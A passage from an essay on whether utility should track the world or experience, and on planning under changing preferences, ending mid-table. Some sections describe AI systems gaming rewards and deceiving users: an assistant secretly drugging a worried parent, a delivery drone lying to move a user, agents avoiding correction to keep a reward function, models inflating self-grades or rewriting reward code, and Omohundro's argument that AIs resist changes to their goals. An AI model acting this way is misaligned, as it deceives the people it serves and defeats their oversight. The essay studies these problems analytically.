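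This shows only that preferences about the world are possible. A reader commenting on de Blanc's essay proposes a test of whether people have them. Your best friend is dying, and you can choose one of two pills. Pill A cures him but leaves you convinced for life that he died. Pill B lets him die but leaves you convinced that he recovered and moved far away, and you will sometimes hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Someone who cared only about their own future experiences would choose Pill B. The commenter presumes that people would choose Pill A.

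Another reader defends the argument by saying that the pleasure is felt in the present. On this account, people say they would die for others because they enjoy thinking of themselves as that sort of person, and if they ever did it, they would be avoiding the pain of losing that self-image. Similarly, someone might choose Pill A to escape a moment of guilt. But that moment would have to be extraordinarily painful to outweigh a lifetime of grief, and the obvious explanation for the guilt is that the person cares about the friend.

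The best reply to de Blanc is that an agent has access only to its perceptions and internal state. To apply a utility function about the world, it must first reconstruct the world from its perceptions, so any such function it can calculate is ultimately a function of perceptions. That is correct, but the conclusion still does not follow. Before taking Pill B, a person can predict from past perceptions alone that the friend will be dead next year and that they themselves will believe the friend is alive. From this same evidence, they will reject Pill B if they judge next year by what they now predict, and choose it if they judge next year by what they will then perceive.

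### A parent, a child and a pill

Leaving experience out would be equally wrong. Even if surgeons could remove an appendix equally well without an anaesthetic, patients would strongly prefer to have one. A utility function that covered only what happens outside the patient's mind would rank the two operations equally. Sotala's complaint that utility functions ignore experience is fair for such a function. But a person's mind is part of the world, so a function over complete outcomes can also give weight to pain and enjoyment.

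Suppose a parent wants their child to be safe. The child may be safe or in danger, the parent may be right or wrong about which, and the parent may have taken a pill that removes all concern for the child. We can score each case in three ways. Utility over the world is 10 if the child is safe. Utility over feelings is 10 if the parent is calm. Utility over current wants is 10 if the parent has whatever they want at the time. We assume a parent who has taken the pill is calm, wants only a quiet evening, and is having one.

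| Case | World | Feelings | Current wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pill, child safe, parent believes the child is safe | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| No pill, child safe, parent believes the child is in danger | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No pill, child in danger, parent believes the child is safe | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| No pill, child in danger, parent believes the child is in danger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pill, child safe, either belief | 10 | 10 | 10 |
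| Pill, child in danger, either belief | 0 | 10 | 10 |

As long as nobody takes the pill, scoring current wants gives the same results as scoring the world. An assistant that maximised the satisfaction of current wants would gain nothing by telling the parent a comforting lie, but it would gain 10 points by secretly giving the pill to a parent whose child was in danger. An assistant that maximised good feelings could raise its score with either the lie or the pill.

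Scoring only the world gives full marks even when a parent lies awake in terror about a child who is safely asleep next door. We could add 2 points for being calm. But then, if the child is in danger, a comforting lie raises the total from 0 to 2, and many parents would rather know the truth. If we also add 3 points for having a true belief, the parent who knows about the danger scores 3 and the deceived parent still scores 2. This last preference is for the mind and the world to match, so it concerns both. These scores leave out the practical use of true beliefs, since a parent who knows that a child is in danger can go and help.

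### Nozick's machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked the same kind of question about a whole life in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Once inside, they would think it was really happening. Everyone could plug in, so nobody would have to stay out to look after others. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in. He thought people want to do certain things and be a certain way, not just have the experience of it.

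Later surveys support him only in part. Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), found that about five in six people declined to plug in. But Felipe De Brigard, in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and then asked whether they would want to leave. They split roughly evenly both when he told them nothing about their real lives and when he told them that they were really rich artists in Monaco. When he told them that they were really in a maximum-security prison, nearly nine in ten chose to stay in the machine.

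Valuing reality doesn't seem to be the only reason people refused Nozick's machine, because then far more of De Brigard's students should have wanted to leave theirs. Many people probably refused because they were attached to the life they already had, and some may have done so because they suspected the machine would break down. But pleasure wasn't the students' only concern either, since about half turned down the life in Monaco. Attachment to one's present life may also be largely attachment to the people in it. The surveys suggest that many people give some weight to reality and that other considerations can outweigh it. They don't justify building an assistant on the assumption that its user cares only about experience or doesn't care about it.

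### Agents that can fool their own sensors

Rats can be drawn into something like Nozick's machine. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre through electrodes, and forgot to eat and sleep. AI researchers call it *wireheading* when an artificial agent similarly manipulates the measurement of its success instead of doing its task.

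*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a *delusion box*, any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. A reward-maximising agent whose reward is part of its observations will program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 for ever.

The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Suppose it gives this a probability *P*, and expects an average reward of *r* if it does not use the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), even if we generously assume a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

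*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it once it is 67% sure that the box exists. If it averages 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box. One has a goal defined by its observations, so it can make itself observe that the goal has been achieved. The other tries to predict its observations, so it can feed itself a predictable sequence. But an agent that seeks knowledge has little use for the box, because it can learn nothing about the outside world from made-up observations. The reward-maximising agent can change only the reward and leave the rest of its observations intact. If the world can also modify the agent's code, Ring and Orseau show in a simple case that the reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like one whose only purpose is to survive, because only losing its code could lower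 its reward.

Daniel Dewey proposed a remedy in *Learning What to Value* (2011). As the LessWrong page on *value learning* describes, he argued that maximising a reward can diverge from maximising what people value. His agent instead considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability that depends on its evidence. It chooses the act *a* that maximises

Σ *P*(*h* | *a*) × Σ *P*(*u* | *h*) × *u*(*h*)

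where *h* is a possible history of everything the agent does and observes, *u* is a possible utility function, and the sums run over all of them. The agent therefore evaluates each future by the utility functions that would seem probable to it in that future.

This works well if the evidence concerns a fact that the agent cannot change. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the method with a drone that should deliver a sandwich to someone's office or home, depending on where they are. Suppose that the person is at the office, that a successful delivery is worth 10, and that deliveries succeed half the time at the office and always at home. Flying to the office has an expected utility of 5. But the drone could phone to say that a pipe has burst at home. The person would rush home and want the sandwich there, so lying has an expected utility of 10. The drone can reach this result without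 misreading any evidence, because it correctly predicts how the call would change what the person wants.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes an agent that first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the things in the model instead of from the observations. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight but who he is confident are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are rather than how they look to him. A film on television would give him false observations, but he would use them to update his model of a make-believe world and leave his model of the real one unchanged.

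In Hibbard's example, the environment has three switches. The agent can see two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. The switches mostly follow a fixed pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them deviates from it. The agent could use a delusion box to set its own observations to anything it liked, but it can predict that it would then miss these deviations and guess less accurately. Like the parent, it needs to see clearly to get what it wants, so it doesn't use the box.

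Hibbard demonstrates this with examples but doesn't prove it for agents in general. If the switches never deviated from the pattern, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need to look. The designer also has to describe in advance what the agent should care about, such as a particular man's health, and the agent must find something in its learned model that fits the description. A bad model can be worse than wireheading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

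### Tampering with the score

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the information a reward function receives, as the delusion box does, from tampering with the reward function itself. They illustrate the second with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the rewards by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximising agent makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects everything.

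One remedy is for the agent to judge every future by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a more generous one later. But if it foresees that a correction would change its behaviour, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though it would always keep its current reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user or step on the squares, and it ends up collecting diamonds. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that treats the user's intention as a hidden fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. This agent goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. It could not gain from the drone's trick, because it assumes that it cannot change the user's intention. That assumption is reasonable for a user who has always wanted diamonds, but not for a person whose preferences the agent can change.

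Language models can learn a simple form of wireheading. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models on three tasks and had them grade their own answers. When one model's grades for its summaries served as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05. When an outside measure of quality was the reward, reward and quality were both about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since self-grades for summaries exceeded quality by about 0.55 even when they did not affect the reward, compared with 0.92 when they were the reward. The experiment gave the models direct control of their scores, so it does not show that they would seek such control.

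*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues that comes closer to showing this. They trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to exploit, and some models went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to do so. This happened less than 1% of the time, and under artificial conditions, but further training did not eliminate it. Milder forms of exploitation are common. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) notes that developers' documentation shows recent leading models earning high reward in ways that violate the developers' intentions, and that this has caused some real-world incidents.

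### Where the person ends and the world begins

The squares that change the rewards in the rocks-and-diamonds grid are physically like any others. Everitt and colleagues point out that stepping on them counts as tampering only because the modeller interprets them as the agent's reward function. If they were part of the puzzle, the same moves would be good play. The designer of an assistant has to make a similar decision about the person it serves. Carroll and colleagues separate the state of the outside world from the person's *cognitive state* (θ), which includes everything in the person that affects how they evaluate events. Carroll and colleagues deliberately leave open what belongs in θ.

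Some cases don't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. A user who has just had breakfast doesn't want the assistant to serve another one, and Carroll and colleagues think it is debatable whether to call this a change in how the user evaluates breakfasts. In practice, the classification often follows by default from the learning method. Existing methods learn biases, cravings and false beliefs along with preferences.

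The line matters because if the modeller treats a user's beliefs as part of the world, the assistant can alter them to get a better score, and it may deceive the user. Carroll and colleagues suggest evaluating each event as the user would if their beliefs were correct. This would stop an assistant from getting a better score by lying to the parent about the child, but not from giving the parent the pill, because a parent who has taken it would know the truth and not mind.

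One could go further and treat the whole cognitive state as part of the world, using a single reward function for both. This is the same device as writing tastes into the outcome. Carroll and colleagues observe that such a function is most naturally read as scoring each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, which is how the table scores current wants. Under that reading, changing the person can raise the score, just as changing the rest of the world can.

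Suppose an assistant can either search for the missing child, with a 60% chance of finding them, or talk the parent out of caring, which always works. If the designer treats the parent's concern as an unpleasant condition to relieve, like a cold room, then searching is worth 6 out of 10 and talking is worth 10. If the designer treats the concern as the standard for judging the result, searching is still worth 6, but talking is worth 0.

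Feelings don't always belong to the standard. Someone who is afraid of flying may ask an assistant to help them get over it. If the designer treats that fear as the standard, the assistant will keep booking trains. The parent's concern and the traveller's fear may be equally strong and unpleasant, so the assistant can't tell from the feeling alone which one it should try to remove. It also needs to know what each person thinks of having the feeling.

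Sotala would also apply the safeguard against rewriting a person's brain to gentler kinds of influence. When people's values conflict, an AI system might nudge them towards whichever set of values would be easiest to satisfy, but only if their existing values allow it. Before talking the parent out of caring about the child, the system would have to consider whether a parent who still cares would agree.

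## Planning when you expect to want something else later

People can often foresee changes in their own preferences. Pettigrew (2021) gives an example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. At 1 pm, he most wants to look at social media for five minutes. His second choice is not to log on, and his last is to stay on for thirty minutes. But he knows that once he has logged on he will want to stay for thirty, and that after logging off he will again think five would have been better. If he always does what he most wants at the time, he will log on and stay for thirty minutes, which was his last choice at 1 pm.

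### The potential addict

A drug makes the same problem more serious. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, sets out an example that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1976. Someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop, and they would rather never start than become an addict. But they know that if they start, they will come to prefer carrying on to stopping. Hammond's argument needs only these rankings, but numbers make it easier to follow:

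| | Try and stop | Abstain | Addiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility today | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Utility after trying | 5 | no longer possible | 8 |

A *naive* planner chooses the plan that looks best today and assumes they will follow it. They try the drug, intending to stop. When the time comes, continuing has utility 8 and stopping has 5, so they continue and become addicted, which is the worst outcome by today's ranking.

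A *sophisticated* planner works backwards. They predict that after trying the drug they would carry on, so trying it leads to addiction, which has utility 0 today. Abstaining has utility 6, so they abstain. The economist Robert Strotz recommended this method in 1955 and called it "consistent planning". The planner rejects every plan they expect to abandon and chooses the best of the rest.

A *resolute* planner tries the drug and then stops. Edward McClennen, the philosopher who developed this method, held that a person can choose the plan that is best today and carry it out later, even if they would by then prefer to do something else. This planner gets the result worth 10 today, but has to choose it later, when it is worth 5 to them and the alternative is worth 8.

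The three planners make different assumptions about their power over later choices. The naive planner assumes they can control those choices and turns out to be wrong. The sophisticated planner predicts later choices and can affect them only by changing which options will be open. The resolute planner relies on a decision made now to determine what they do later. Resolute choice therefore requires a person who can cooperate with their future self, and *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes its psychological feasibility as a fundamental problem.

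The disagreement is partly about how people behave. If the potential addict has a 70% chance of keeping a resolution to stop, trying the drug has an expected utility today of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so even a sophisticated planner would try it. With these numbers, trying is the better choice for anyone whose chance of stopping is above 60%.

The remaining disagreement is about whether it would be rational to stop when one no longer wants to. Pettigrew's example shows an advantage of resolute choice. Once he has logged on, he prefers thirty minutes to five, but he also prefers five minutes to none. So his earlier and later selves both prefer five minutes to not logging on, yet the sophisticated planner doesn't log on. Both selves would do better if the later one could be relied on to log off after five minutes. But at 1:05 he has already had his five minutes, and he won't lose them by staying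 on. He needs some reason to follow the plan even though doing so no longer benefits him.

Pettigrew objects that resolute choice demands too much. Once someone could plan their whole life, they would have to choose the plan that best satisfied their preferences at that moment and follow it until they died. They could never rationally act on a new preference. He sees no reason why past preferences should have so much control over later choices. A defender could limit the method to short plans, but would then have to explain which plans people must follow and for how long.

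### Tied to the mast

Someone who doubts their own resolve can take the later choice away. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Pettigrew could install an app at 12:59 that logs him off after five minutes.

Suppose a clinic could guarantee that the potential addict stopped in time. Trying and stopping has utility 10 and abstaining has utility 6, so a sophisticated planner would accept any fee that lowered their utility by less than 4. Binding requires only control over which options will be available, not willpower. It usually has a fee or some other drawback, so the planner gets slightly less than 10.

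Binding is most appealing when the later preference looks like a lapse. Pettigrew also imagines Fernando, whose pension scheme offers him an irreversible option to give 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. Fernando wants to sign up now, but expects that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Signing would bind him as effectively as the ropes bound Odysseus. But Fernando will not be under a spell when he retires, and wanting to help one's children is a good reason to keep some money.

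All these methods depend on foresight. Odysseus knew to prepare for the Sirens because Circe had warned him. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) notes that earlier writers, himself included, treated the story as an example of changing tastes. He now also uses it to show how badly a rational planner can do when their model leaves out an important possibility. He suggests that planners stop mapping out future choices at some point and estimate how good their position will be from there, as chess programs do. Someone who expects their preferences to change would still have to decide whether to base that estimate on today's preferences or later ones.

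### Trades that end in a loss

A common argument against some patterns of preference is that a trader could exploit them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) gives a simple example of circular preferences. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis could drive from city to city for ever, spending time and fuel only to return to where they started.

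Preferences that change over time can lead to a similar loss, even if they are consistent at each moment. Suppose a concertgoer has a ticket to an opera in December. In June they prefer jazz and would pay up to £10 to exchange the ticket for a jazz concert on the same night. They also know that by November they will prefer opera again and will be willing to pay up to £10 to change back. A dealer charges £5 for each exchange. If the concertgoer makes both exchanges, they end up with their original ticket and £10 less. They would have been better off refusing both, by their preferences in June as well as in November.

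The dealer can count on this profit only from a naive planner. A sophisticated planner who expects the November offer will see in June that they are going to hear the opera either way, and will keep their £5. A resolute planner will pay for the jazz ticket and refuse to change back. The dealer could still profit from a sophisticated planner by hiding the second offer. But the example mainly shows that acting on each preference without looking ahead can lose money.

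Changing tastes don't always make a person exploitable. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, by Selden and Wei, identifies conditions under which the naive and sophisticated planners choose the same plan even though their tastes change. A single unchanging utility function can then represent that plan, and the person never revises it. Selden and Wei say this can reduce the problem of Dutch books, which are sets of trades or bets that guarantee a loss.

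Derek Parfit suggested that discounting one's distant future, or caring less about it, can be rational because people have weaker psychological connections, such as shared memories and intentions, with their more distant selves. The standard version of this defence also counts psychological continuity, the unbroken chain of connections that links even distant stages of a life. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that the resulting pattern of discounting leaves people open to exploitation.

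We can see why with invented numbers. Suppose half of a person's concern for their future depends on continuity and never fades, while the other half depends on connections and halves every year. A benefit now has a weight of 1, a benefit in one year 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and a benefit in two years 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. For simplicity, suppose also that money earns no interest and has value only when the person receives it.

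Suppose a person values money due in one year at 0.75 of its face value, and money due in two years at 0.625. They are due to receive £100 in a year, which is worth £75 to them today. A dealer offers £125 in two years instead, which is worth about £78, so they pay £1 to switch. A year later, the £125 is still a year away and is worth about £94, less than £100 now, so they pay another £1 to switch back. They receive the £100 they would have had anyway, minus £2 in fees. This can't happen if the weight falls by the same proportion with each year of delay, because the passage of time then never reverses the person's ranking of the two sums.

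Pettigrew replies that someone can be exploitable without being irrational. To see why this is plausible, suppose two sisters share the concert ticket, and one decides what to do with it in June and the other in November. If one likes jazz and the other opera, the dealer can take £10 from them by exploiting their disagreement, even though neither sister's preferences are irrational.

The stages of one life are less separate than two sisters, since they share a bank account and the earlier stage can often predict what the later one will do. This is a good reason to plan ahead, but not to keep the same preferences forever. The sophisticated concertgoer protects their money while their tastes go on changing. The exploitation argument therefore counts more against careless planning than against changing preferences. It also gives no reason to prefer sophisticated or resolute planning in the simple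 ticket case, since both avoid the loss.

### The brochure and the street hawkers

In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn argues that the models economists use cannot settle the choice between sophisticated and resolute planning. He thinks each method is reasonable in some cases, but that the models leave out the information needed to identify those cases.

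A *local decision model*, in Spohn's terms, describes a person at one time by their options, probabilities and utilities. A *global decision model* is a tree of possible futures with a separate local model at each point where the person makes a choice, so their preferences can differ from one point to the next. Strotz, Hammond and McClennen all worked with models of this form or an equivalent one. They disagreed about which rule to apply to the tree, but assumed that the tree contained all the information needed to apply it.

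Spohn tests this assumption with pairs of situations that have the same decision tree. In one situation, he is reading a travel brochure late in the evening and badly wants to book a trip for €3,000. He can resolve to go to the agency first thing in the morning without reconsidering, or he can sleep on it and perhaps find that he no longer wants to go. In the other situation, he is about to walk down a street full of hawkers selling cheap ornaments. He doesn't think the goods are worth the €20 the hawkers ask, or even the €5 they might eventually accept. He can ignore the hawkers, or he can listen and perhaps let them talk him into buying something.

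In both situations, what he prefers today has utility 1 and the alternative has utility 0. He can protect today's preference, or expose it to a 50% chance of reversing. If it reverses, he will act on the new preference. By today's utilities, protecting it is worth 1 and exposing it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The sophisticated planner will therefore ignore the hawkers and shut out all doubts about the trip. A resolute planner will also book the trip and buy no ornaments, whatever they come to prefer. Yet many people would ignore the hawkers but sleep on the decision about the trip, because they distrust a glossy brochure's influence on them.

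Spohn grants that neither choice is objectively required. Someone could also defend the standard models by adding detail, such as the chance that a night's sleep will reveal how much the man would enjoy the trip. Spohn expects that critics could then construct new pairs of examples to match the more detailed models, and he admits that the dispute would be hard to settle. But the relevant detail here seems to be how far the man trusts the state of mind in which he will decide, and if modellers have to add that, they have accepted Spohn's main point.

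He suggests that the missing information is whether the person regards a later position as *superior* or *inferior* for making the decision. Learning something usually puts people in a better position to decide, while forgetting, emotional turmoil and seduction put them in a worse one. This judgement can vary, since someone may have learned to trust their rare moments of excitement more than their sober ones.

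This would explain why binding the potential addict seems sensible, while binding Fernando seems less clearly so. How long a preference lasts is not enough to explain the difference. Pettigrew observes that people tend to side with their earlier preferences when the later ones are brief and depend on being in a particular situation, such as sitting at a poker table. In the brochure case, though, the brief excitement comes first. Spohn does not say how to turn judgements of superiority into a general rule, which he calls a much more complicated task.

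### Gandhi and the pill

An agent may be able to prevent a change in its preferences instead of planning around it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their utility functions unless something counteracts this tendency.

In his example, a malicious arsonist tries to turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them. Suppose the agent's utility is the number of books that survive, and it looks after a library of a thousand. It expects all thousand to survive if it keeps its utility function and none to survive if it accepts the change, so it refuses. After the change it would be fully satisfied with a heap of ashes, but it makes the decision using its current utility function, which gives that satisfaction no weight.

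The same reasoning applies to people with strong convictions. On the forum LessWrong, erratio imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him but leave his other values unchanged. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want his future self to do things that he now finds unacceptable.

The argument assumes that the agent foresees what the change will make it do and judges the result by its present utility function. An agent that didn't look ahead could accept the arsonist's suggestion without realising what would follow, much as the naive planner tries the drug. An agent that scored each moment by the utility function it had at that moment, like the assistant that gained by giving the worried parent a pill, might even welcome the change if burning books were easier than preserving them.

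An agent that judges by its present values will resist most changes to them, but Omohundro recognises exceptions. An agent's utility function could be about the function itself, so that the agent does best by changing it. A complicated function might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts was worthwhile. More realistically, an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harmed it, even if doing so harmed it badly, and let its opponents see this. If the threat deterred them, the change would have served the agent's original goals. erratio asks whether Gandhi should take the pill if he were the only person who could stop a researcher from completing a dangerous AI. His present concern for human life might then favour taking it.

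*Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, a LessWrong post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), accepts that an agent with a fixed goal would usually protect it, but objects that this doesn't explain why an AI would have a fixed goal in the first place. It describes the assumed design as a *wrapper* around all the system's abilities. The wrapper always pursues one final goal and decides which abilities to use, and nothing inside it can change the goal. The wrapper explains why such a system plays chess, but not why it wins, which depends on its skill at chess.

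Humans don't seem to have a wrapper. Their goals change, and they often welcome this, yet they became far more capable than other apes. The post concludes that great ability does not require a fixed goal. The question matters because an AI with a wrapper and the wrong goal would resist correction, while people might be able to persuade an AI without one that it was wrong, or it might be morally uncertain as people are.

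One respondent to the post argues that unstable goals tend to become stable. For example, if a woman turns into a werewolf at every full moon and keeps turning on a switch that the werewolf keeps turning off, both waste their effort. Each would do better if one set of goals controlled them all the time, though they disagree about which. The woman might chain up the werewolf or find a cure, or the two might agree on a compromise, such as an average of their utility functions. This is a good argument about an agent whose goals alternate and conflict sharply, but it applies less well to someone whose values drift slowly in ways they can't foresee or don't mind.

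Another respondent expects learning systems to have many values whose influence depends on the situation, and thinks that existing values can give a system reasons to acquire new ones. Someone who follows rules such as "don't steal" may find that these rules don't help them choose between charities. They might then adopt the principle of doing the most good when making that choice, except where it conflicts with the rules. This would change their values, but in a way that their existing values support. Both respondents are predicting what training will produce, and reasoning about ideal agents alone can't settle that.

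If an AI's goals do develop, designers would have a different task from the one most alignment research has assumed. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* describes it as designing a higher-level function that guides the agent's developing aims towards a stable state in which it behaves in line with human values. Omohundro's argument would apply to the agent at every stage. If the agent judged only by its current aims, and could foresee that the function would replace them, it would usually have a reason to disable the function.

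## Weighing the values of past, present and future selves

A sophisticated planner who refuses an addictive drug predicts what they would want after trying it, but decides by what they want today. Few people would object to this when the later preference is an addict's, but it is harder to defend when the choice is whether to become a parent. Pettigrew spent more than ten years unsure whether to adopt a child. He knew he would dislike having less time for his friends, but he had watched other people become parents and start to value time with their child more. It was not obvious whether he should decide by his present values or by the ones he might acquire.

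The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called such choices *big decisions*. Krister Bykvist, in a 2006 paper on prudence for changing selves, considers someone who knows they will prefer being single if they marry, and being married if they stay single. The rule "do what you will later prefer" doesn't help this person, because they will later prefer the alternative whatever they do. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) adds that people may be unable to know in advance how much they would value the life they are considering.

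### Seeing red and becoming a parent

Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes what someone values, and *epistemically transformative* if it teaches them something they could not have learned any other way. Tasting durian, a fruit that many people love and many hate, is usually only epistemically transformative. Paul also uses Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. However much physics Mary knows, she learns something new when she first sees red. Paul argues that becoming a parent is like this for some people. They can't learn what it will be like from babysitting or novels, and what it is like partly determines how much they will value it, so they lack a number they need to calculate expected utility.

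Pettigrew and several other philosophers reply that people can be uncertain about their own utilities, just as they can be uncertain about the weather. Suppose 30% of parents value being a parent at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. Someone with no better information can use these figures as probabilities. Becoming a parent then has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8. If staying childless has utility 1, they should stay childless. They need to know how much they are likely to value being a parent, but not what being a parent is like.

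Paul objects that people who decide in this way leave their own point of view out of the choice and let data about strangers determine their future. Pettigrew answers that they are using the data as evidence about their *own* utilities, which is different from adopting the majority's moral opinions because they have none themselves. Sarah Moss objects that a gay man thinking of adopting can't rule out that gay fathers, or adoptive parents, differ greatly from parents in general. She holds that in such an important decision his probabilities therefore don't amount to knowledge, and that he needs knowledge to act on them. Pettigrew thinks this standard is too high. A doctor whose treatment cured 98% of patients in a trial may also be unable to rule out that her own patient belongs to an unusual group.

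Paul advises choosing by how much one values discovering what the new life is like. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else that matters about being a parent, so it is no better than considering only the moral value of the choice. His reply to Paul seems right, but its answer depends on the quality of the survey, and it does not solve the original problem. Someone certain that they value parenthood at −2 now and would value it at 10 after having a child would still have to decide which number to use.

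### One true utility function

A person whose values change would not have to choose between their earlier and later utilities if both were estimates of the same thing. On a view that Pettigrew calls the One True Utility Solution, there is a single objectively correct utility function, and what a person values at any time reflects their beliefs about it, so a change in values is a change in belief.

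Effie is 20 and thinking of joining the army. She thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be objectively worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5, the same as civilian life. She expects that by 30 she will be 90% sure of one answer or the other, and so will value a soldier's life at 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks these are equally likely, and their average is 5. Her present estimate already allows for how her view may change, so she can use it as it is.

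This view works less well for Fernando, who already knows that he will care less about charity when he retires and more about leaving money to his children. He still has to decide whether to trust his present opinion or his future one. Pettigrew's main objection is that the view requires an extremely strong form of objectivity. Many people believe that some values, such as a love of cruelty, are mistaken, but it is much harder to believe that there is exactly one correct figure for how much better it is to be a physicist than a musician.

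Pettigrew also rejects the fixed-taste view and the proposal that people should defer to their preferences about which preferences to have. In a 2021 review of the book, Strohmaier suggests that this proposal deserves more than the three pages Pettigrew gives it.

### Aneri's two careers

Pettigrew's own proposal, the Aggregate Utility Solution, treats a person as a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. What each self values is a *local* utility. The present self, who has to make the decision, should make it by *global* utilities, which are weighted averages of the local ones:

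*U*(*s*) = Σ *wᵢ* × *uᵢ*(*s*)

Here *s* is a complete possible future, including how the person's values develop in it. *uᵢ*(*s*) is the utility that the self at time *i* in that future assigns to it, and *wᵢ* is that self's weight. The weights sum to 1 and none is negative. The value of an act *a* is then its expected global utility:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*)

where the probabilities are those of the present self.

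Aneri has two job offers, one as a police officer and one as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than deciding things for herself, and a police officer gets to decide very little. But she knows people's values tend to adapt to their work. Research by the psychologist Anat Bardi and colleagues suggests that police training changes people's values in this way, and doesn't just attract people who already have them.

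Suppose that Aneri now gives conservation work 10 and police work 3. If she joined the police, she would come to give police work 11. If she chose conservation, her values would stay as they are. We ignore her past selves and give her present self the same weight *w* in both futures, so her later self has the weight 1 − *w*:

| | Present self | Later self in that career | Global utility |
|---|---|---|---|
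| Police | 3 | 11 | 11 − 8*w* |
| Conservation | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Aneri should join the police only if 11 − 8*w* is more than 10, so *w* must be below 1/8. As an officer, she would be only slightly better suited to her job than she is now to conservation, so even a small weight for her present self makes conservation the better choice. Pettigrew's own figures are 3 now and 10 later for police work, and 5 throughout for conservation. With those figures, she should join the police if *w* is below 5/7.

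Uncertainty about how her values will change can also reverse the result. Suppose *w* is 0.1. Joining the police then has a global utility of 10.2 if her values adapt and 3 if they don't. With a 70% chance that they adapt, its expected global utility is 0.7 × 10.2 + 0.3 × 3 = 8.04, which is lower than that of conservation.

Only the selves who exist in a possible future count in evaluating it. As a police officer, Aneri might give conservation work a utility of 1, but that number is irrelevant to the future where Aneri chooses conservation, because the police officer self doesn't exist there. In Bykvist's marriage case, suppose the person would value being married at 4 if they married, and being single at 5 if they stayed single. If their present self is indifferent, then under this rule they should stay single. The rule disregards the fact that they will later wish they had married, just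 as it would disregard their regret if they had married.

### Why average utilities?

The selves' rankings could be combined as in an election, but Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet three modest conditions. The conditions are that the combined ranking puts one option above another whenever every self does, that no single self's ranking always decides the combined one, and that the combined ranking of two options depends only on how the selves rank those two.

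Pettigrew's more basic objection is that rankings leave out how strongly each self cares. Suppose three selves give option A utilities of 10, 4 and 7, and option B utilities of 1, 5 and 3. The averages are 7 for A and 3 for B. Three other selves give A utilities of 5, 1 and 6, and B utilities of 4, 10 and 4, so the averages are 4 for A and 6 for B. In both groups, two selves prefer A and one prefers B, so a method that uses only rankings has to treat the groups alike.

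Averaging the selves' expected utilities would take account of strength, but expected utilities mix values with beliefs. Pettigrew illustrates the problem with a couple, Isaak and Jeremy, who are choosing a restaurant. Each restaurant has two menus, and both will serve menu 1 or both will serve menu 2:

| | Italian, menu 1 | Italian, menu 2 | Thai, menu 1 | Thai, menu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaak | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
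| Jeremy | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

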